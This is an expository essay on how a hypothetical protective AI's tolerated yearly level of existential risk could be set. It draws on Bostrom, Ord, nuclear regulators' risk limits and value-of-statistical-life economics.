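# Who Should Set the Level of Existential Risk That a Protective AI Tolerates

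## Why a protective AI needs a tolerated level of risk

An existential risk is the chance of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. A protective AI is a hypothetical, very capable AI with the task and the power to keep humanity safe from such an event. Governments and scientists already face smaller versions of the question of how much danger of this kind to accept when each further reduction leaves people with less wealth, knowledge or freedom. For a protective AI, the answer would be a number called its tolerated level, which is the probability of existential catastrophe per year that the AI leaves in place because lowering it further is not worth what people would lose. Somebody has to set this number, or at least choose the procedure for setting it.

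Under the standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a risk is existential if a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half covers cases in which nobody dies, such as humanity surviving under a tyranny that no one could ever overthrow. It is less settled who counts as "humanity". Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that the loss of life on Earth should not count as an existential catastrophe if humans, or successors like them in the ways that matter, were living equally good lives on other planets.

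Bostrom bases his probabilities on what people know at the time, so a hazard can count as a risk even if it later turns out to have been imaginary. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but nobody could yet be certain of that, so Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk at the time. He adds that societies learned to handle epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, which does not work for existential risks because nobody would survive the first error to learn from it.

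*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), contains the closest published sketch of a protective AI. It describes a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a massive force of robots. The system's built-in goals would include stopping any technology that threatened its work, helping to abolish disease and scarcity, and handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would also have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. Goertzel's list of goals does not specify how much risk the system should tolerate.

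### Why zero is not on offer

Some hazards lie outside anyone's control. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that vast lava floods, which probably played a large part in three of the five great mass extinctions, occur once every 20 to 30 million years. Exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts close enough to strip away much of the ozone layer occur once every 250 to 500 million years. A very capable AI might deflect an asteroid, but it is harder to see what it could do about an eruption that lasts hundreds of thousands of years. It is harder still to see what it could do about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light, so no warning could arrive before it.

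Physicists disagree about how large this unavoidable remaining risk is. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom reasoned from the Earth's rather late formation. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, they argued, observers should mostly find themselves on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that such events probably sterilise a habitable planet no more than about once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* rejects this inference. If catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting any given time does not depend on when it formed, so the date of the Earth's formation is not evidence of the rate.

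Limits of knowledge put a second floor under the risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives only the probability of disaster on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument. The probability that matters is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

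Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw alone then contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce this contribution but never eliminate it. A protective AI would presumably make fewer mistakes than a panel of physicists, but it could not rule out a flaw in its own reasoning either, because checking an argument requires another argument, which may also be flawed.

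An AI that permitted only actions proven to carry zero risk would have to forbid everything. Ord and his co-authors considered this objection using the example of dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove will not destroy the world. They answer that where no plausible mechanism for disaster exists, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal, so the two possibilities cancel. This answer does not apply to an experiment for which somebody has described a mechanism, however far-fetched.

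People also create dangers. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins list nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI among them, and suspect that technologies nobody has yet developed may be the greatest direct threat. Estimates vary widely. For extinction by an engineered pathogen, the review cites both a judgement of "extremely low" and the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of up to 1 in 30 for the coming century. Since people cause these dangers, they could in principle stop causing them, and sometimes they would seem to give up little by doing so. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to one narrow line of research, work on "mirror bacteria". These are synthetic organisms with the reverse of normal molecular handedness, which might evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants.

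A general solution would require far greater sacrifices. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government that learned of this early might close every physics department, but students and spies would eventually work out or leak the secret. It might confiscate glass and batteries, but would then need informants, police raids and savage penalties to prevent hoarding. Bostrom's most complete remedy is to make everyone wear a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the recordings in real time and send anything suspicious to human officers. He calculates that monitoring the whole world this way, at about $140 per person per year, would take less than 1% of global economic output. The harm from constant surveillance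 would clearly outweigh the expense. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides, but warns readers not to infer that he finds them weak.

His argument also suggests why the last part of the danger would be the hardest to remove. Some people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He roughly estimates that halving their number would cut the risk from easy means of mass destruction by only 5 or 10%, because with the worst technologies one such person is enough. This problem would remain even if the AI behaved well. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, holds that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it gives and the lower barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not any system escapes control.

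Past some point, protection could add to the risk it is supposed to reduce. Permanent surveillance of everyone might become the kind of tyranny that the definition of existential catastrophe includes. The protector might also fail. Goertzel concedes that his AI Nanny could misinterpret its own goals and that building it would carry some risk. Ord takes a similar view in passages from *The Precipice* that *what is existential security* reproduces. He calls zero risk "an impossible target" and thinks that attempts to reach it may well be counterproductive.

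### How a yearly risk accumulates

A small yearly risk is easy to misjudge because its effect depends on how long it lasts. If the probability of catastrophe is r in each year, humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − r. It gets through n years with probability (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that the catastrophe happens at some point in those n years is what is left over:

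1 − (1 − r)^n

While the cumulative risk is small, it is close to r × n, so doubling the time roughly doubles the risk. Over longer periods, it grows more slowly and approaches certainty.

| Risk per year | Over 100 years | Over 10,000 years | Over 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1% | about 63% | practically certain |
| 1 in 1 million | about 0.01% | about 1% | about 63% |
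| 1 in 10 million | about 0.001% | about 0.1% | about 10% |

The same reasoning, applied in reverse, puts an upper limit on the natural risk. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk had been 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would have been roughly one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. It is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year, or below 1 in 870,000 if the two-million-year record of the whole genus *Homo* is a fair guide. Ord's best guess, given on the podcast Clearer Thinking, is about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. The method can't be used to estimate the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, because no earlier humans faced them. Snyder-Beattie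 and his co-authors suspect that these newer risks are much larger.

A tolerated existential risk of one in 10,000 a year would be many times the natural risk, although it sounds cautious. The total would grow with time, reaching about 2% over the 200 years of Goertzel's AI Nanny. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also considers a guardian that holds back superintelligence for ever. No constant level of risk is safe for such a guardian in the very long run.

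In *The Precipice*, Ord calculates that if existential risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be better than 90%. He therefore describes a risk budget for the whole of the future, which each generation uses up part of and none can replenish. *what is existential security* adds that a constant level would also be acceptable if it were low enough. At 1 in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1%.

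### Four possible sources of the level

Individuals have already decided how much existential risk to tolerate, more or less on their own. The physicist Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have called off the first tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no calculation that could have produced this figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made it up. Kent, himself a physicist, complained that little had changed. Regulators set limits for industrial hazards such as nuclear waste, but for experiments that might conceivably end the world, laboratories relied on the personal opinions of whichever scientists they chose to consult.

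A protective AI could take its level from at least four sources.

Under expert calculation, specialists in risk, economics and the relevant sciences would set the tolerated level of risk. They would compare the benefits and drawbacks of each reduction in risk on a common scale, and stop where the drawbacks of a further reduction outweighed its benefits.

Under democratic choice, the public would set the tolerated level of risk by direct vote, through elected representatives or through a panel of ordinary citizens. Kent leans this way when he writes that policy on catastrophe risks should properly rest on the majority view.

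Individual consent would be based on each person's right to accept or refuse danger. People could risk their own lives as they liked, but they would need the agreement of anyone else their activities endangered.

Under extrapolated preference, or extrapolated volition, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Goertzel describes an early proposal of this kind by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a specialised AI would distil a single system of values from the aspirations of all human beings.

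### An invented research programme

In an invented case with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, one million volunteers join a medical research programme. Each accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year, so about 1,000 are expected to die each year. The programme's findings save 2,000 lives a year worldwide, but the work also adds a 1 in 10 million chance each year of an accident that kills all 8 billion people on Earth.

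Multiplying that chance by the number of people who would die gives 800 expected deaths a year. This is an average over many years, in nearly all of which nobody would die of this cause, but in about one in ten million of them everybody would. The figure counts only people alive today and leaves out the generations that would never be born.

The arithmetic has a precedent. Around 2000, physicists examined whether a new collider at the Brookhaven laboratory in the US might create a particle that would convert the Earth into "strange matter", a lifeless form of matter. One group put the probability at no more than 2 in 100 million over the machine's ten years of operation. Kent multiplied this by a world population of 6 billion and got 120 deaths. He stressed that this was an upper limit and that the true risk was exactly zero if current theory is right. Even so, he argued, nobody would have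 authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, so the upper limit could not be reassuring by itself. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on the question at CERN, the European physics laboratory, thought it "absurd" to multiply the two numbers.

In the invented case, the probabilities are given as correct, which sets aside the doubts that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg raised about any estimate so small. The protective AI must still decide whether it should allow the programme to go ahead. The volunteers have agreed to their own risk, but most of the 8 billion people have not agreed to any, and some of those who have not agreed will owe their lives to the results.

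## Stating exactly what is to be tolerated

A protective AI instructed to tolerate "one in a million" would not know from that alone what to do about the medical research programme. The programme's chance of killing everyone is 1 in 10 million in any one year, but about 1 in 100,000 if it runs for a century. Each person's risk of dying from it is 1 in 10 million a year, which makes 800 expected deaths a year worldwide. These figures all describe the same danger, though some sound much worse than others. Before a number can serve as a limit, somebody has to specify what period it covers, which sources of danger count towards it, and whether it applies to each person or to humanity as a whole.

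### The unit, the baseline and the people exposed

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, had to make these choices when it published numerical limits for nuclear risk. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) defines risk as the probability of a specified event "in a specified period or as the result of a specified situation". For example, lightning kills about one person in 10 million each year, while surgical anaesthesia killed about one patient in 25,000 per operation, by HSE's figures from the early 1970s.

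When a limit applies to each unit of activity, total risk can still grow as activity increases. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Airlines that together flew 50 million hours a year could meet this rule and still expect one such failure every 20 years. If they flew twice as much, they could expect one every 10 years. This is tolerable in aviation because other people survive a crash and can investigate it. Extinction must not happen even once, so it is better to limit the total risk per year.

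The tolerated level is a total of this kind, and it includes the risk from natural hazards. Ord's best guess for that risk alone was about one in a million per year. If he is right, a total limit of one in a million per year would leave no room for any human activity that added existential risk. The alternative is to limit only the risk that each activity adds, but then somebody has to define the baseline. A system for deflecting asteroids might create a small risk of misuse while removing a larger risk from space. The AI might forbid the system under a limit on added risk alone, but would not under a limit on the net change. HSE described an ideal calculation that would compare the net harm and benefit of nuclear power with those of alternatives such as fossil fuels, but admitted that there were no agreed accounting rules.

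The last choice concerns who bears the risk. HSE distinguishes individual risk, the chance that a particular person comes to harm, from societal risk, which covers the full toll of a large accident, including economic and political damage. The medical programme gives each person on Earth the same yearly chance of death as lightning does in Britain. If lightning were as dangerous everywhere as it is in Britain, it would kill about 800 people a year, which is also the programme's expected yearly toll. But lightning would kill about that many every year, while the programme would kill either nobody or everybody. Individual risk and expected deaths are the same in both cases, so to distinguish them the AI needs a limit on the probability of the catastrophe itself.

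### Lasting risks and one-off risks

Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which persist as long as a condition lasts, from step risks, which come once, during a transition. Nuclear war is a state risk because every year that countries keep nuclear weapons ready to fire brings another chance of it. The possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere was a step risk because it ended with the test.

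People can reduce a lasting risk by lowering the yearly chance or by getting out of the dangerous condition sooner. Hurrying does not help with a one-off risk, and may make it worse by cutting short the preparation. The two can also pull against each other. Suppose humanity faces a lasting risk of r per year for the next n years, and a transition would end it at a one-off risk of q. Going ahead at once gives better odds of survival than never going ahead if

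q < 1 − (1 − r)^n

A lasting risk of 1 in 10,000 per year adds up to about 2% over 200 years, so a transition with a 1% risk would improve the odds. But if ten years of preparation would halve that 1%, waiting would be better still, because the delay would add about 0.1 percentage points of lasting risk and cut the transition risk by 0.5 percentage points.

A yearly limit works badly in such a case. In the year of the transition the risk is 1%, a hundred times a limit of 1 in 10,000. Averaged over a century, the same risk just meets the limit. Britain's present nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), faces smaller versions of this problem, for instance when workers break into the containment of an old plant to dismantle it. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, in a draft of July 2026, allows periods of heightened risk if the operator can justify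 them. The operator may not rely solely on averaging the risk over a longer time, or solely on the argument that the period is short. Inspectors should also be wary of operators who keep extending the period of heightened risk.

The medical programme poses a continuing risk, since each year of work brings a new chance of the accident. Switching on a protective AI would be a one-off risk, and so would the handover to a more intelligent system that Goertzel planned for his AI Nanny. The tolerated level is a yearly figure, so it does not determine how much risk to take in either step, and they would need a separate limit.

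### Where the nuclear limits came from

HSE wrote its document because Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a planned reactor at Sizewell, recommended in 1986 that it publish guidelines on tolerable risk for the public and Parliament to respond to. HSE began by finding the highest risk of death that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted, about 1 in 1,000 per year, and made this the limit for workers. It set the limit for members of the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 per year, which happened to match the average risk of dying on the roads. At the bottom of the scale, it called a risk of one in a million per year "broadly acceptable". This is roughly the risk of electrocution at home, which people do not change their behaviour to avoid.

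Operators must make any risk to the public in the band between the two figures "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who tolerate a risk put up with it for some benefit and keep trying to reduce it. The UK government's *nuclear regulatory review 2025* (2025) reports that, in practice, an operator at the top of the band could refuse a safety measure only if it cost about ten times as much as the benefit, while at the bottom the cost only had to equal the benefit. The protective AI's tolerated level is more like the point at which an operator may stop reducing the risk than the ceiling of 1 in 10,000.

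American nuclear operators have a similar duty to keep radiation doses as far below the legal limits as they reasonably can. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now wants to abolish this duty after 50 years. One radiation physicist told him that it had forced companies into ever stricter measures and that nobody agreed on what was "reasonable". The Commission's 1986 safety goals instead limit risk to a fraction of what people already face. For people living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death, and the plant's operation no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer. If the AI applied the same fraction to existential risk, with Ord's guess of one in a million per year as the natural level, human activity could add only one in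 a billion, a hundredth of what the medical programme would add.

For accidents that kill many people at once, HSE again looked for precedents. The designers of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding, had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 per year. After safety improvements, the industrial sites at Canvey Island had a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per year of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 was about the most that society would tolerate for a major disaster, and that people could reasonably demand a lower risk where they had a choice, as they did with nuclear power. Under ONR's much stricter draft, a site's chance of a radiation accident that kills 100 or more people is unacceptable above 1 in 100,000 per year, and inspectors should not press for improvements if it is below 1 in 10 million.

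These rules were written for factories and reactors, but the medical programme's figures fit them easily enough.

| Limit, per year | Unacceptable above | No further effort needed below | Medical programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 for each volunteer |
| HSE, member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| ONR, accident killing 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

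The volunteers' risk is at the limit of what HSE would tolerate for workers. Everyone else's is well inside the broadly acceptable region. Even by the limit for large accidents, the programme's risk is exactly at the level where inspectors should stop asking for further precautions. This last result is odd, and it arises because the category "100 or more" includes both the death of 100 people and the death of 8 billion.

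A limit that kept tightening as the death toll rose would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide how fast it should tighten. ONR does something similar for radiation doses to people off the site, lowering the maximum frequency tenfold for each tenfold increase in dose. If the limit for deaths fell in the same proportion, starting from 1 in 100,000 for 100 deaths, it would be 1 in 8 trillion per year for 8 billion deaths, and the medical programme would exceed it by a factor of 800,000. Dam safety bodies have been more lenient. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists a limit of 1 in 1,000 for an individual and 1 in 10,000 for a population of 1,000, so a thousandfold larger toll makes the limit only ten times stricter. At that rate, the limit for 8 billion deaths would be about 1 in 43 million, and the programme would exceed it by a factor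 of four.

Industrial safety records cannot settle which rate is right for extinction. HSE and its successors justified their numbers by pointing to dangers that people already live with, but nobody has lived with a known, deliberately tolerated chance of human extinction long enough to show that they find it tolerable. Even for reactors, HSE insisted that Parliament and the public should weigh the benefits against the risks. The 2025 review criticised the government for failing to define tolerability and leaving regulators to fill the gap. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the energy minister, Michael Shanks (2026), promised an expert panel to examine how regulators interpret the framework, and ONR (2026) plans to revise its figures when the panel reports. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that by the end of September some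 of the promised clarifications of how to define the risks were more than 90 days late.

### Many small risks, one budget

The medical programme's risk is well below a limit of one in a million per year, and a thousand similar programmes would each meet that limit too. Their combined risk would be 1 in 10,000 per year, or about 1% per century. If each of the thousand were exactly at the limit, all would still comply, but the combined risk would be 1 in 1,000 per year, or more than 9% per century.

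HSE had anticipated this problem. In 1988 it proposed a limit for a whole programme of modern reactors, judging that one considerable accident in 10,000 years across the programme would be barely tolerable. It dropped this overall limit in the 1992 revision because nobody knew how risky future designs would be, and competing companies would propose new stations one at a time. HSE instead limited the risk from each plant, and left the total to a very broad estimate whenever somebody proposed another. It also could not include French reactors in its calculations, although an accident at some of them could in principle have affected southern Britain.

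The UK government's review found that there is still nobody with an overall duty to manage the combined risk across nuclear defence and decommissioning, where delaying safety work at a dockyard can make operations at sea more dangerous. It called for a "controlling mind" in each sector to look at the total risk and apportion it from the top down. A protective AI would be well placed to do this for existential risk, since it would look at risks across the whole world.

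The AI would still have to divide the total among activities. Suppose it allowed all human activities a combined risk of one in a million per year. If a thousand programmes had equal shares, each would get one in a billion, a hundredth of what the medical programme needs. Equal shares would also encourage cheating, because a large programme could claim ten shares by registering as ten small ones. If the AI handed out the budget in order of application, trivial projects might use it up before a valuable one applied. Giving larger shares to more valuable activities seems better, but the AI would then need a way to compare the value of medical research with that of every other activity that carries a risk.

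### When the argument is weaker than the number

A limit on probability also has to specify *which* probability. By the formula from Ord and colleagues, the true risk of a disaster X can never be lower than the part that comes from a possible flaw in the safety argument A:

P(X) ≥ P(X | not A) × P(not A)

With the illustrative 1 in 1,000 for each factor, a reported risk of one in a million is too low by only a factor of two. HSE made a similar but cruder allowance in 1988. It calculated the chance of an uncontrolled release from a reactor at about one in a million per year, then allowed for up to a tenfold increase to cover human error and anything else it could not quantify. A tenfold allowance may be generous at one in a million, but it would be far too small at one in a billion, because the danger from a flawed argument does not shrink with the reported figure.

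One in 1,000 is a moderate estimate of how often careful arguments fail. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1 or 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know a life may depend on their arithmetic. In 1954 the physicists who designed an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

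The best-known analysis of strange matter for the Brookhaven collider put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. Over ten years, this is the 2 in 100 million that Kent converted into 120 expected deaths. The argument had around 30 steps. Ord and his co-authors calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. Even if an error left only a one in a million chance of disaster, that would add 3 in a billion to the risk, which is more than the analysis's upper limit for the total.

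The argument had a flaw. It relied on the Earth, the Moon and the stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected figure was less than one in a trillion per year, so finding the flaw did not reveal a greater danger, although their method of correcting it also has critics.

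The physicists Giddings and Mangano examined whether CERN's Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They gave three arguments, each of which would still offer some protection if the ones before it failed, and Ord and his co-authors praise this approach. The analysis gives no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of less than 1 in 10^40 in a talk at Oxford. That might be a fair reading of the physics if all of it is correct, but as an overall probability it would require more confidence in human reasoning than is justified.

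Ord and colleagues then asked what would make the collider acceptable to someone who set the limit at 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the product of the two factors in the formula would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. They granted that the safety argument might have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if it *was* flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument. This is the most debatable step, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and someone who finds black holes that destroy the planet far-fetched on other grounds could reasonably choose a figure much lower than 0.15%. But that figure would be a judgement about what lies beyond current physics, and whether the collider passed would depend on it.

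They point out that their own reasoning could also be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that people should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% chance that they shouldn't is enough to raise a stated risk of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

We have assumed that the medical programme's risk of 1 in 10 million is correct. If that figure came from a real safety report, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the report and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if there was one, the risk would be about 1.1 in a million per year. The programme would then exceed the limit, although the original figure was only a tenth of it.

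## Pricing the risk with the value of a statistical life

Dividing a budget of risk among medical research, power stations and other activities requires a way to compare their worth. Government economists make such comparisons in money. They estimate what people will pay to make their own deaths slightly less likely, and recommend a safety measure if it costs less than that. A protective AI could follow the same rule, reducing existential risk until the next reduction would cost people more than it was worth to them. The remaining risk would be the tolerated level.

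### Where the price comes from

*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains the method with an example. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to cut their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. With that cut, one fewer of them would die on average, and between them they would pay $10 million. This sum is the value of a statistical life (VSL). For a single person, it is the payment divided by the reduction in risk:

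VSL = $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million

EPA's rules typically cut each person's risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000 per year. The VSL is a price for changes of that size or smaller, not the amount anybody would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

Economists estimate what people will pay to reduce their risk of death by observing their behavior or by surveying them. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that employers pay extra to people who service nuclear reactors or fly new planes, and that households buy smoke alarms and bike helmets. US agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys. Both methods are imperfect, since workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are and survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state.

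The US health department's central figure for the value of a statistical life in 2026 is $14.1 million, within a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The current update of the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) uses $14.2 million. EPA still starts from $7.4 million in 2006 dollars and adjusts it to the year of the analysis. A round $10 million is therefore on the low side for Americans today, though convenient for arithmetic.

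The American VSL is much too high for the world as a whole. People with less money pay less for safety, and economists usually assume that the VSL rises in proportion to income. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) used that assumption in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* to estimate a global average of $3.76 million in international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. The average was $10.29 million in high-income countries and $0.36 million in low-income ones, so one death in the first group would count as much as 28 in the second. Very few studies have asked people in poor countries directly, and most of these figures are extrapolated from American data.

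Within the United States, agencies do not follow this logic. EPA uses one figure for rich and poor, young and old. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued children at twice the adult figure, but it withdrew the guidance in February 2026. The Commission objected in its Federal Register notice (2026) that the evidence came from only four surveys and that a person's value would halve on their 18th birthday. The single price is a political choice, and an AI that used one price for the whole world would make the same choice on a larger scale.

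In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain. Robinson objects in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* that leaving a benefit out of the analysis amounts to valuing it at zero. For one particle rule, EPA had expected benefits of more than $22 billion in 2032 against costs of about $590 million. Estimates of existential risk are far less certain than estimates of deaths from air pollution, so if uncertainty justified leaving a danger unpriced, an AI that worked by cost-benefit analysis would do nothing about extinction.

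### Very small and very large risks

The American judge Richard Posner was one of the first to put a dollar value on human extinction, in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). The book covers asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism, and *The Big One* (Parson 2007) examines its claim that one simple cost-benefit framework can deal with all of them. Posner's figures are hard to reconcile, because he apparently put a lower cost on human extinction than on the deaths of a third of Americans. In a talk reported by Reason magazine, he put the cost of a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, made up of $7 million per life and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. His estimate for human extinction was $600 trillion, a figure that a hostile review in Mises Daily singled out for ridicule.

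The difference comes from how Posner treated very small probabilities. He conjectured that the amount people will pay to avoid a risk falls faster than the risk itself, until they ask for no compensation for bearing it, so he used a much lower value of life for remote dangers. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of whether a court could stop a particle collider, rejects this, arguing that a life does not become less valuable when the threat to it becomes less likely. At $5 million each, 6 billion lives come to $30 quadrillion, fifty times Posner's figure.

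Some people do the opposite of what Posner expected. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) discusses a 1998 experiment in which the economists Chanel and Chichilnisky offered subjects $220,000 to swallow one pill from a billion identical ones, one of which was deadly. About half refused. At a VSL of $10 million, a one in a billion risk of death is worth one cent, so those who refused turned down 22 million times the standard price. An AI that inferred the value of a life from these refusals would have to set it above $220 trillion, and could permit almost nothing.

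Large risks cause a different problem, because people cannot pay more than they have. At $10 million per life, removing a 10% risk of death would be worth $1 million to each person, or about 12 years of American GDP per head. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, expresses the payment as a share of consumption instead. In their model, a planner acting for everyone would give up 70% or more of consumption every year to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction.

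The VSL is most reliable between these extremes, for risks like the 1 in 10,000 changes that economists often study. The medical research programme exposes each outsider to a thousandth of that risk. Multiplying the VSL by such a small risk is a reasonable convention, and it keeps the AI from treating a danger differently when somebody splits it into pieces, but nobody has observed what people pay to avoid risks that small.

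### A budget for preventing catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley apply the ordinary method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the three dangers to get a risk of at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. An American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

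They propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and reduce the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

1. With fewer than 9 billion people on Earth, a catastrophe would kill any given American with a probability of at least 5/9. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
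2. Across 330 million Americans, this avoids 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million per death, the bottom of DOT's range for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays at the start and the benefit arrives ten years later, a discount rate of 7% per year reduces it to $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10, or $646 billion.

The package's benefits exceed its cost by about $250 billion. They would still exceed it if the government counted only people alive today, because those people would gain about 80% of the years of life saved.

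The VSL and the discount rate are both deliberately cautious. The 0.1-point reduction in risk is harder to check because nobody has a way to measure it. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match what we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They consider 0.5 points a better estimate. But if the true figure were below about 0.06 points, the package would fail the test on their cautious assumptions.

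Their target is also broader than existential risk, since it includes catastrophes that humanity could recover from, such as a war that killed 5 billion people. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the existential risk from one at only 0.1%. Spending to save the most lives in the near future may therefore address different dangers than spending to protect humanity's survival.

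Shulman and Thornley oppose governments aiming directly at human survival. A "strong longtermist" policy, based on the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, could justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk. The government might raise taxes on consumption, cut pensions and medical care, pay researchers to stay away from slightly dangerous subjects, and build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would reject such a policy. Shulman and Thornley argue that cost-benefit analysis is democratically acceptable because it starts from what citizens are willing to pay, and so rarely requires much more of them than is in their own interest.

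Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) had argued that extinction is so grave that preventing it could be cost-effective even if it is very improbable. Shulman and Thornley also warn advocates against mixing the two standards by counting all future generations in the benefit and then comparing the result with the price governments normally pay to save a life, because that price is based on how people value their own safety. The calculation can include concern for posterity as something citizens are willing to pay for. If Americans would each give $5 a year to help humanity recover from a disaster, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

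Ord disagrees that longtermism overshoots in this way. Many moral views treat human extinction as especially bad, some of them because of what we owe to the past, and he sees no reason they should all demand vast sacrifices. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still hold that there are limits to what a government may force its citizens to give up. Ord's own proposal was modest. He wanted the world to raise its spending on existential risk from the current thousandth of a percent of its income to at least a hundred times that, and perhaps to 1% in the longer term.

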